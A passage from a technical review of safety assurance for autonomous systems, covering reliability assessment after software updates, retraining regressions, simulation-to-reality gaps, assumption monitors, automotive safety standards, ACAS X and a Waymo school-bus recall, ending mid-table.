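Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give an example. An assessor is 99% sure that an old program fails on at most 0.1% of demands, the occasions on which it has to act. The assessor is also 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Both beliefs are true with a probability of at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.89. In the worst case, the new program fails on every demand in the remaining 11%, so its expected failure probability before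 any tests is

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111.

A program that always fails cannot pass even one test. After n tests without a failure, the worst case is therefore a program with some failure probability z, low enough to have survived the tests but high enough to do harm. The expected failure probability becomes

[0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.89 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ],

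with the z that makes this as large as possible. For ten tests, that z is about 9.6%. The last column of the table adds a belief that the old program has a 50% chance of being perfect, meaning that it never fails.

| Tests of the new program, all passed | Worst-case expected failure probability | The same, if the old program may be perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.0047 |
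| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.000037 |

Ten tests improve the result by a factor of more than 20, but the result never falls below 0.001 without the belief in perfection. The stated beliefs allow both programs to fail on exactly 0.1% of demands, and no number of successful tests removes that possibility from the worst case. An assessor might argue that a simple shutdown program is perfect, but this would be much harder to argue for a program that drives through a town.

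Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old program's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one, which seems cautious when the new program is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, this would give an expected failure probability of about 0.000009 after 100,000 successful tests, while the worst case is 0.000026, about three times as high. The gap arises because the change may have turned a terrible program, which tests would soon have exposed, into a mediocre one that can pass a great many tests.

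The result depends on why people believe the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues discuss several reasons. Developers may have added an independent monitor that can only make the system safer, so the new version fails only where the old one did. They may have removed a known fault, though repairs sometimes introduce new ones, and past projects can show how often. Or they may have written a new program from scratch by better methods. This last reason concerns programs of that kind in general, and with it, a longer clean record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. In one set of examples, confidence rose until the record reached about 500 million runs, then fell.

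If runners from club B beat runners from club A in nine out of ten random pairings, B's runner is the safer bet, unless A's runner turns out to be an Olympic champion. Similarly, an old program with an extraordinary record may be an unusually good one that an ordinary method produced by luck.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this effect with a stronger condition, unconditional improvement. The developers must be confident, with probability φ, that the new version is no worse however good the old one was. This suits an added monitor or the removal of a known weakness. If the old version has an extremely long record without failures, and the new one completes m runs without a failure, the confidence that its failure probability is at most p is at least

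φ(1 − ε)^m / [φ(1 − ε)^m + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^m],

where ε is a stricter target that the developers were aiming for. For the delivery vehicle, let φ be 90%, p 1 in 10,000 and ε 1 in 100,000. The confidence is 90% before any new runs and reaches 95% after about 8,300, compared with 30,000 for a test from zero. (The two percentages mean different things, because this one depends on the stated beliefs.) The formula does not apply if the developers changed the vehicle to deliver parcels faster, since better performance does not imply better safety.

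Old evidence can also be worth much less than this. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with its software unchanged. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates for future work. The old records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that a log that gives the number of failures but not their type, such as a needless or a missed intervention, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

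Developers need less evidence at the start if they release a system gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates this with aircraft. A new type may complete 1,000 test flights before certification, but the whole fleet may eventually make a hundred million or more. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops this approach for autonomous vehicles. The delivery company could likewise install an update on a few vehicles first.

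### Tracing what a change affects

Developers can use change-impact analysis to try to find out which of the old evidence a change affects, instead of discounting all of it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends assessing the impact and risks of each proposed change, planning what to verify again, and updating the safety case at the end. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes recording, for each change, what changed, which safeguard depends on it, what was rechecked, and which hazards remain.

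The analysis is easier if the safety argument is modular. Each component then has its own argument and a contract, like those in FIDDle, that specifies what the other components may rely on. If a new brake controller still delivers at least 2.5 m/s² of deceleration on a wet road, the developers can keep the stopping-distance calculation and the sensor tests.

Statistical evidence can be modular too. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* calculates a program's reliability from the reliability of each path through its code and how often the program takes that path. After an update, developers measure only the affected paths again. Suppose the delivery vehicle has a clear road in 90% of its runs and fails in 1 of 100,000 of these. In the other 10% it has to avoid an obstacle, and it fails in 1 of 10,000. Its overall failure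 probability is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.000019.

If the developers rewrite the avoidance routine, they need to retest only the second path. But if the new routine also reacts to shadows and runs 30% of the time, the total rises to 0.000037, even though neither path has become less reliable. A change can therefore invalidate evidence about an unchanged component by altering how often the vehicle uses it.

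Components can also affect each other in ways that the modular argument leaves out. If new camera software slows down a processor that the brake program shares, the reaction time might rise from 0.5 to 1 s. At 8 m/s on a wet road, the vehicle would then need 20.8 m to stop instead of 16.8 m, so it would hit an obstacle 20 m away even though its brake program had not changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that an update process is safe only if developers also recheck the assumptions behind run-time safeguards such as monitors. Several versions share the road while an update spreads through a fleet, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends that developers ensure these versions interact safely.

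### Does retraining preserve what already worked?

Change-impact analysis helps least with neural networks, because retraining can change a network's response to almost any input. Researchers call a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Average performance can hide negative flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a small example in which two updates have the same net effect on accuracy, but one causes negative flips in 1 of 10 cases and the other in 3 of 10.

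Developers would save work if they could predict which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines this for language models, using multiple-choice and mathematics questions. No signal was reliable for every update, so developers cannot rely on a single one to choose which cases to retest.

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) had more success at limiting the damage. Its repair intervenes mainly when the original driving program seems headed for a state from which it could not recover. The repaired program was safe in 117 of the 244 scenarios that had been unsafe. It also remained safe in 1,451 of the 1,464 that had been safe, while a comparison program remained safe in only 871. The repair lowered the overall failure rate from 14.3% to 8.2%, but it caused new failures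 in 13 scenarios, or 0.9% of those that had been safe. That is worthwhile for a program that fails this often, but a vehicle that fails in 1 of 10,000 runs would fail about 90 times as often if it lost 0.9% of its successes.

Other methods try to prevent negative flips during training, but they have drawbacks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), on image recognition, notes that protecting what a network has already learned can make it worse at recognising newly added classes. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites earlier work that reduced negative flips by choosing weights between those of the old and new networks. Developers generally can't do this when they replace a component with an independently trained one, which is the case *RAGFlip* studies.

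Even one negative flip refutes the claim that the new version fails only where the old one did. Developers can still argue that a retrained network is no worse overall if they run both versions in the same randomly chosen conditions and count the runs in which only one of them fails. In the driving study, only the original program failed in 117 runs, and only the repaired one failed in 13. The comparison takes many runs when failures are rare. Suppose the old version fails in 1 of 10,000 runs, and retraining removes half of these failures without adding any. The developers would need at least five runs in which only the old version fails, because if the versions were equally good, five runs in which only one fails would all be failures of the old version with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Collecting them would take 100,000 runs on average, more than three times as many as testing the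 new version from scratch.

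## How are the model and its assumptions checked against the real world?

Developers who retest every new version do much of the testing in simulation, because hundreds of thousands of real runs would take too long. The results apply to the real machine only if the simulator resembles it in the respects that matter for the test. Before release, developers can check this by running the same tests on the simulator and the machine. After release, they can use monitors that signal when an assumption behind the model fails.

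### Where a model can replace the system

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on the question it is used to answer. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a validity frame as the set of contexts in which a model can replace the system for questions about chosen properties. To find this set, developers run the same experiment on the system and the model, then compare the distance between the results with a threshold.

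In one example, researchers compared two models of a resistor, a component that limits electric current. One model treats its resistance as constant, and the other lets it change with temperature. The researchers measured the real resistance at five temperatures and accepted a model wherever it was within 0.1 Ω of the measurement. The second model passed at all five, but the constant model failed only at 180 °C, so they inferred a validity frame of 31 to 144 °C for it. Within that range, engineers can use the constant model, which takes less computation, and switch to the other when the resistor gets hotter.

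The inference assumes that nothing unusual happens between the measured points. That is reasonable for a resistor but less so for a road, which might give good grip at −10 °C, when it is dry, and at 10 °C, but be slippery at 0 °C, when rainwater freezes on it. The frame also covers only the conditions that somebody varied or recorded. Mittal and colleagues note that the constant model also fails at high signal frequencies, which the resistor experiment did not test because it used direct current.

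The threshold for acceptable model error should depend on the question being asked. The delivery vehicle's dry-road model predicts that it will stop within 17.5 m from 10 m/s, but on a damp road it needs 19.3 m. This 1.8 m error doesn't change the answer to whether the vehicle stops within 20 m, but it matters a great deal when checking whether the vehicle keeps a gap of one metre.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

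In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether failures seen in simulation also happen with a real car. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of a test site in California. In their scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

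About 2% of 1,294 simulated test cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to run on the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. The track tests used a real Lincoln running the open-source driving program Apollo, and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
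|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 15 track runs whose simulated versions were safe, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second.

The simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests. Setting up the equipment took about eight people half a day, and some 25 runs took another half day, so randomly chosen cases would mostly have wasted the team's time. But the percentages are imprecise: even if the eight runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% would run from about 24% to 91%. The researchers also picked the cases deliberately, so the figures don't show how often simulated results carry over to the real world in general.

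Both failed test cases produced at least two unsafe runs on the track, so both failures were real, although neither occurred in every run. It would therefore be wrong to treat three of the eight failures as artefacts of the simulator. One of the marginal cases had a smallest distance of 5.85 m in simulation and between 1.94 and 6.36 m on the track. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. A developer who sees no failure in a single track run should therefore be slow to dismiss the simulated failure.

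### Newer comparisons

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which parts of a simulation cause such differences. They drove a small vehicle around indoor tracks with obstacles and compared four ways of testing it:

- in pure simulation, both the vehicle and its sensor data are virtual;
- in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real vehicle moves, but its driving program receives simulated sensor data;
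- in mixed reality, the program receives real sensor data with virtual objects added;
- in real-world testing, everything is real.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing made the motion more realistic, but the simulated images remained a problem. Differences in perception affected the vehicle's behaviour more than differences in motion did. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and reproduced real failures better than the other two methods. This suggests that a team with a limited budget should first make the sensor data more realistic, at least for a vehicle that relies on a camera. The result is less certain to apply to a full-sized car at high speed, where tyres and suspension matter more than in a toy-sized laboratory vehicle.

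Few studies compare whether a test has the same outcome in simulation and in reality, which is what matters most for validation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) examines 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions. Only 34 of the 235 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Measures of sensor data and perception appeared in 107.

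The survey distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces failures that do not occur in reality. More realistic images may reduce both, but comparing images alone cannot show that they do. For example, a simulated street could look almost perfect but lack the sunset glare that blinds the delivery vehicle's camera.

### From component errors to a bound for the whole system

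Developers often know how accurate each component model is, but not how wrong the combined prediction could be. For a simple system they can calculate this. Suppose the delivery vehicle drives at 8 m/s on a wet road. The model predicts a stop within 16.8 m, which leaves 3.2 m to spare. Measurements (invented here) give the largest error in each part of the model:

| Quantity | Value in the model | Largest error | Margin lost |
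|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.74 m |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.80 m |
| Braking | 2.5 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 1.02 m |
| Sensor range | 20 m | 0.5 m | 0.50 m |

The last column shows each error multiplied by the rate at which it reduces the margin. For example, near 8 m/s every extra metre per second adds about 3.7 m to the stopping distance, so an error of 0.2 m/s reduces the margin by 0.74 m. The reductions add up to 3.06 m, which seems to leave 14 cm.

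But this shortcut treats the errors separately, and they make each other worse. A delayed reaction costs more at a higher speed, and so does weak braking. With all the errors at their worst, the stopping distance is

0.6 × 8.2 + 8.2² / (2 × 2.3) ≈ 19.54 m,

while the sensor detects the obstacle at 19.5 m. The vehicle hits it, though only just. Developers who need a guarantee have to use the exact worst case or add an allowance for what the shortcut leaves out.

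The developers could argue that four errors will rarely be at their worst together. This is usually true if the errors are independent, but the developers would need evidence of that, because heavy rain can weaken the brakes and shorten the sensor's range at the same time.

Errors can also accumulate, because each action affects what the machine observes next. Suppose the model's error grows by a factor L at every step and each step adds a new error of at most δ. After n steps the error is at most

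δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

If δ is 1 cm and L is 1.1, the error bound is 16 cm after ten steps and 11.6 m after fifty. If L is 0.9, because the controller corrects a tenth of the deviation at every step, the error never exceeds 10 cm. A component error that is harmless in one system can therefore ruin the prediction in another.

Developers can also compare whole trajectories. If they know the largest possible deviation between real and simulated trajectories, they can tighten the specification by that amount, as in Abate's method for abstractions. Fremont and colleagues measured the deviation with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest difference in position or timing between two trajectories. They recreated four track runs in the simulator and found an average distance of between 5 and 11, in metres or seconds, between the real and simulated trajectories. They concluded that the simulator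 was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car. Even a small distance across these four runs would not have been enough, because a guarantee requires a limit on the deviation in every run it covers.

### Calculating what a neural network must get right

The error of a neural network that interprets camera images is hard to bound because nobody can describe every image it might receive. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead analyse the system without the camera and the network, and calculate which sequences of network outputs would keep it safe.

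The result is the weakest assumption. If the network satisfies it, the system is safe, and any network that keeps the system safe satisfies it. The assumption therefore forbids nothing unnecessarily, given the signals it refers to. The algorithm works on a state machine:

1. It combines the controller with a model of the machine's motion and marks every violation of the safety property as an error. The network's estimates may take any value.
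2. It hides all the events that the assumption may not refer to.
3. It works backwards from the errors and marks every state from which an error could follow without another estimate in between. At that point no network could prevent the error.
4. It groups together states that the visible events cannot distinguish. If one state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
5. It allows all sequences that the system can never produce, since there is no reason to forbid them.
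6. It removes the errors and every step that leads to them. What remains is the assumption.

The researchers applied this to a model of TaxiNet. The plane had to stay within 8 m of the centreline and never turn more than 35° away from it. The coarsest version of the model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right, and the plane's heading into left, straight and right. The network estimates both, and the controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The table shows four of the seven states the plane can reach, and the other three are mirror images of the last three rows.

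| Position and heading | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | No change | Left, heading left | Right, heading right |
| Right, heading right | **Leaves the taxiway** | Right, straight | **Turns too far** |
| Right, straight | No change | Centre, heading left | **Leaves the taxiway** |
| Centre, heading left | Left, heading left | **Turns too far** | Centre, straight |

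Suppose the plane is on the centreline, but the network places it on the left. The controller turns right, and the plane ends up on the right, heading right. Now only a left turn is safe. If the network's next estimate is "centre, straight", the controller will steer the plane off the taxiway. A run-time monitor that follows this table can signal as soon as it receives the estimate, before the plane moves.

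The network can be safe even when its estimate is wrong. When the plane is on the right and heading right, three of the nine possible estimates lead to a left turn, including the wrong estimate "centre, heading right". Developers can use such conditions as requirements for training and testing the network.

The combined model of the controller and the plane has 99 states, but the assumption has only seven. Dividing the taxiway much more finely increased the model to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and the program computed the assumption in 82 seconds. A monitor of this size is easy to run on board.

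During operation, the plane cannot compare the estimates with its true position, because it relies on the network to find that position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore built the monitor from an assumption about the estimates alone. Such an assumption can rule out sequences of estimates that would be safe, and sometimes no such assumption exists. For example, if gusts of wind could push the plane off the taxiway whatever the controller did, no sequence of estimates would guarantee safety.

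A monitor can also be safe but impractical. The researchers measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and calculated how often it would violate the assumption. Their published rates imply about a 26% chance of a forbidden estimate when the plane is on the right and heading right. The probability of at least one violation approached 100% as runs got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In their model, the system aborts after a violation. A taxiing plane can usually stop and wait for a pilot, but an airline would not want it to do so on every trip.

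### One model for the proof and the monitor

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) address a different weakness of proofs in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*. Developers may verify a program against one description of its surroundings and monitor it against another. In their method, the assumptions about the surroundings are written once, and a tool translates them into both a model for the model checker and a monitor for the running system. The monitor therefore checks for exactly those events that the proof's assumptions exclude.

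In the 2021 version of their cruise control, Ferrando and colleagues assume that the driver accelerates only when it is safe to do so, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These assumptions reduced the number of states to check from 7,378 to 2,947 and the checking time from about 12 minutes to four and a half minutes. For a simulated Mars rover, the model checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them.

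The second assumption about the car looks doubtful because the cruise control can accelerate to the speed limit by itself. The proof would not reveal this, but the monitor should report it the first time it happens.

The researchers tested the first assumption by changing the program so that it no longer overrode the driver. They wanted to prove that the car would always eventually either classify the situation as safe or brake. This was false without assumptions, because a driver could keep accelerating in a dangerous situation, but the proof succeeded once they assumed that no driver does this. In the simulator, someone could still cause a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor reported the violation at the moment of acceleration.

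If the monitor reports a violated assumption during testing, the developers begin another round of the design-validation loop, in which they revise the assumption, repeat the proof and run the monitor again. After release, the system needs a fallback, such as handing control to a person, because the proof no longer applies once an assumption is violated, even though the violation may not be dangerous.

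ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives a monitor from an already proved safe model of the controller and the physical motion. The monitor checks conditions on measured values, and ModelPlex also produces a proof that the model allows any step satisfying those conditions.

The delivery vehicle's proved model might include the assumption that the brakes deliver at least 2.5 m/s². If the monitor compares speeds every 0.1 s, the speed has to fall by at least 0.25 m/s between two readings while the vehicle brakes. A fall from 8 to only 7.9 m/s shows that the vehicle no longer matches the model. The monitor can also check the controller's commands before they take effect. If faulty software commands 9 m/s, from which the vehicle would need 20.7 m to stop, the monitor can reject the command and slow the vehicle down instead. This works even if the controller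 is an unverified neural network, as long as the fallback is safe.

### Monitors that signal too late

The Bosch procedure requires assumption monitors at every level of the design, but a monitor can signal too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the delivery vehicle is driving at 8 m/s on an icy street when an obstacle appears 20 m ahead. It starts to brake after 4 m, and a tenth of a second later the monitor correctly reports that the brakes are too weak. With only 1 m/s² of deceleration, the vehicle still hits the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s.

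This monitor guarantees only a record of the failed assumption. The record can help the developers repair the design, but it comes too late to protect anyone in the vehicle's path. To prevent the collision, the signal has to come while the vehicle can still reach a safe state. On ice, the vehicle would have to slow to about 5.8 m/s before an obstacle came into range, and slowing to that speed from 8 m/s takes about 15 m.

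The vehicle could test its brakes gently at the start of every street, when nothing is in the way. It would then have to assume that the rest of the street is no more slippery than the first few metres. An early warning usually depends on such an assumption, because the monitor has to predict conditions it cannot measure yet.

### A monitor that watches the wrong quantity

*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor could have worked perfectly and never signalled a problem. A small drone had to fly through an apartment and keep at least 200 mm from the walls. At one point its localisation system reported 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm, so the controller treated the requirement as satisfied and continued. The drone repeatedly hit the wall, although the researchers found no fault in the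 program.

A monitor that compared the reported distance with 200 mm would have shared the controller's error, like the delivery vehicle's constraint monitor, which assumed dry-road braking. It could have checked only whether the reported distance was large enough. To detect the problem, it would have needed a second source of distance data that stayed accurate when the localisation system failed to, such as a separate range sensor or cameras in the room.

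The TaxiNet monitor receives only estimates and works out the plane's position from the commands they lead to. If a crosswind pushes the plane sideways while the controller steers straight, the monitor stays in the state "centre, straight" and permits commands that are no longer safe. Its guarantee depends on the model of the plane's motion, so developers would need another monitor to check that model.

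The drone's developers had written down the assumption that failed, which was that the estimated position would remain "sufficiently accurate" for the controller to keep its distance. But nobody can monitor that assumption without a figure for the acceptable error. Di Placido and colleagues suggest modelling the expected error and having the drone keep a larger estimated distance when the error grows. If the error never exceeds 20 mm, an estimated distance of 220 mm is enough. In the incident, however, the true distance kept shrinking while the estimate stayed at the required value, so a fixed allowance would only have delayed the collision.

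### Reusing failed assumptions

Di Placido and colleagues use the term "design illusion" for continued reliance on an assumption that has failed, together with the false confidence this creates. To locate where such illusions arise, they distinguish four kinds of behaviour:

- **Assumed behaviour** is what the developers have in mind before they write anything down. They imagine a drone that follows the walls without touching them.
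- **Expected behaviour** is what their formal model describes. In the model, the drone stays 200 mm from the wall because the estimated distance is accurate.
- **Expected behaviour under illusions** is what the same model describes in a context where one of its assumptions is false. The model has not changed, but its prediction of 200 mm is now wrong.
- **Observed behaviour** is what people measure when the system runs, in simulation or in operation. The real drone comes within 190 mm and later hits the wall.

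The second kind corresponds to T̄ in the work of Poddey and colleagues. The first has no symbol there, but separating it is useful because people can lose information when they turn an idea into a model. The fourth resembles T†, but its weakness is that it also includes simulated behaviour. If the simulator gives the drone perfect localisation, the observed distance will be 200 mm and will appear to confirm the model. This is the misleading argument again, so developers should record whether an observation comes from a simulator or a real flight.

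The paper cites the conference version of the Bosch work and argues that it detects violated assumptions without treating them as knowledge for later designs. Its authors propose a process in four steps:

1. **Identify.** Developers search models and code for assumptions, then use data from operation to find repeated deviations that they can trace to one of them.
2. **Classify.** They record whether the assumption was explicit or hidden, and whether it concerns perception, computation or physical action.
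3. **Characterise.** They record where the assumption came from, in which conditions it holds, how confident they are in it, and what happens if it fails.
4. **Leverage.** They use these records to correct the current model and to warn the designers of later systems.

For the drone, the record might show that the localisation error grows near cluttered or reflective surfaces, that this causes a collision, and that the drone should slow down or hover near them. The conditions in such a record amount to a validity frame for one assumption.

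The proposal is still conceptual. The paper reports no working tool and no trial in which a record from one project improved another. It leaves automatic extraction and measures of an assumption's validity to future work, and acknowledges that hidden assumptions are hard to extract. Waiting for repeated deviations is also risky, because for a delivery vehicle each deviation could be a collision.

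Even a simple catalogue kept by hand could help if its entries are general enough to apply to a different machine. The delivery vehicle's developers would learn little from "The drone drifted near the kitchen cabinet", but an entry such as "A sensor's stated accuracy may not hold outside the conditions of its test" could have prompted them to ask about fog.

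## How has the loop worked in standards and in deployed systems?

Industry standards for road vehicles prescribe a version of the design-validation loop but leave the hardest judgements to developers. Public records show parts of the loop in use in an aircraft warning system and in driverless taxis.

### ISO 26262 and the design it takes as given

ISO 26262 covers harm to people from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Developers start from an item definition, which describes the function they are building and how it interacts with its surroundings. Poddey and colleagues observe that the standard requires an adequate definition but gives no guidance on producing one. It does give good support for the later steps of systematic development and handling hardware failures.

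Suppose the delivery vehicle's item definition gives its braking deceleration as 4 m/s². The standard would help the developers reduce the chance that a valve sticks or that the processor never sends the brake command, but it would not help them discover that the figure is wrong in the rain.

ISO 26262 also requires a safety validation, in which developers use examination and tests to establish that the safety goals are sufficient and that the vehicle achieves them. It defines malfunctioning behaviour to include unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". Nobody intended the delivery vehicle to hit obstacles on wet roads, so the definition arguably covers that collision. Poddey and colleagues conclude that the standard poses the full validation problem but supports only the part that developers can solve by verification. They think this support might be enough for a simple system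 in a well-defined context.

### The loop in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 fills some of this gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a broken part, and it also covers foreseeable misuse. Betschinske and colleagues summarise the activities in the published standard, and the table applies those activities to the delivery vehicle.

| Activity | What the developers do | Delivery vehicle |
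|---|---|---|
| Specify | Describe the function and the design | Drive at 10 m/s and brake at 4 m/s² |
| Identify hazards | Find behaviour that could cause harm and set criteria for acceptable remaining risk | Stopping too late; no more collisions than human couriers cause |
| Find insufficiencies | Look for weaknesses and for the conditions that trigger them | The design needs more grip than a wet road gives |
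| Modify | Improve a component or restrict the function, then return to the specification | Drive at 8 m/s |
| Plan the checks | Choose methods and targets that can show whether the criteria are met | Brake tests, simulation and a test fleet |
| Test known scenarios | Check the hazardous situations found so far | Emergency stops on wet asphalt |
| Test unknown scenarios | Explore real traffic and run long fleet tests | A test vehicle detects an obstacle late in fog |
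| Decide on release | Review the results and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | Recommend release, or go back |
| Monitor | Check in the field whether the risk estimate was right | Icy stops turn out to be more common than expected |

The search for hazards extends beyond the operational design domain. For example, the delivery vehicle's developers would have to consider what happens if it strays from its residential streets onto a main road. They can drop a type of hazardous behaviour only if each hazard it leads to is either generally controllable or harmless.

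The standard lists several principles that developers can use to set the criteria. One is that the system must prevent more harm than it causes, and another is that it must be at least as safe as comparable existing systems. Betschinske and colleagues note that all the listed principles need a benchmark. The choice of benchmark can determine the result. A vehicle that injures fewer people than couriers in vans may injure more than couriers on bicycles, so someone must specify which couriers it replaces.

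In the standard's terms, rain is a triggering condition and the design's dependence on good grip is the insufficiency. Poddey and colleagues insist that the insufficiency matters more, because triggering events are only samples of what can expose it. Developers who start from the insufficiency can look for a speed that is safe at any grip level likely on the streets, without having to list every cause of a slippery road.

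### Does the published standard answer the Bosch criticism?

Poddey and colleagues reviewed a draft of ISO 21448. They credited it with explicitly calling for repeated refinement of the specification, which ISO 26262 did not do. But the draft covered only driver assistance up to level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, where a person supervises the car at all times. It relied heavily on statistical methods from driver assistance and gave little support for repairing hazards that nobody had predicted and no monitor detected (region 5 of their diagram). They urged the draft's editors not to neglect continued validation after release when extending it to higher levels.

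In principle, the 2022 edition addresses much of this. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it covers level 1 to level 5, at which no human driver is needed anywhere. Developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the criteria, and must define a process for monitoring the system in the field. This includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

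The edition does less to solve the problem of representativeness. The chosen tests must sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, including all those the system can reasonably be expected to meet in its lifetime. Poddey and colleagues consider this hard to establish in an open context. The standard's worked example of emergency braking is still about driver assistance, and Betschinske and colleagues write that the same derivation for higher levels of automation would require an infeasible amount of driving.

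A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving systems, was more lenient. It suggested that about as much real-world test driving as for level 2 "seems appropriate" for level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. That would keep testing affordable, but nobody supervises a level 3 car while it drives, so the safety argument would have to rely more on other evidence.

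Some of that evidence can only come after release, for example from the safety-case indicators that UL 4600 requires. The United Nations regulation of June 2026 also requires manufacturers to continue monitoring and reporting on systems in service after approval.

### ACAS X: one design, three kinds of check

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS. Both systems advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the approach behind ACAS X in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Engineers specify a probability model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each undesirable event, such as a near collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer then calculates which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation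 and stores the results in a table.

The engineers test the table on many simulated encounters. If it alerts too often or too late, they adjust the costs or the model and compute a new table. The simulations measure how often, on average, aircraft come too close and pilots receive needless alerts.

Averages can hide rare failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) searched a prototype for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision. They found such sequences in encounters with one other aircraft and with several. The search found more failures, and more likely ones, than random simulation did.

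The third check was a proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) determined the positions in which a given piece of advice is safe, assuming that the pilot follows it after a limited delay and with a minimum acceleration, and that the other aircraft holds its course.

In an example with invented figures, two aircraft are at the same height and one pilot is advised to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until reaching that rate. If the aircraft would meet in 20 seconds, the pilot will have climbed about 336 feet by then, more than the 100 feet needed to avoid a near collision. If they would meet in 8 seconds, the pilot will have climbed only 36 feet, so the advice is unsafe. The proof covers all such cases by describing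 the region of safe positions.

When the researchers compared these regions with the advice in the real system, they found conflicts. Each conflict gives engineers a specific situation to examine, which they might not have found from the average results or from a search that favours likely failures. A conflict is not necessarily a design error, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later, and a proof about a single piece of advice doesn't account for that.

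### A recall as one round of the loop

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that folds out from the side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo described the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers notify the regulator of a recall.

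Two functions of the driving software had interacted badly. The first was meant to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The second predicted what other road users would do. A software release of August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed the prediction method. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstruction to the school bus and made it drive on.

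The first function, which predated the problem, relied on the assumption that a car helps a priority vehicle by getting out of its way. This is false for a school bus letting children cross. The old prediction method had apparently never exposed the error. Checking the new method alone could also have missed it, because the fault lay in how another function used the predictions.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
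|---|---|
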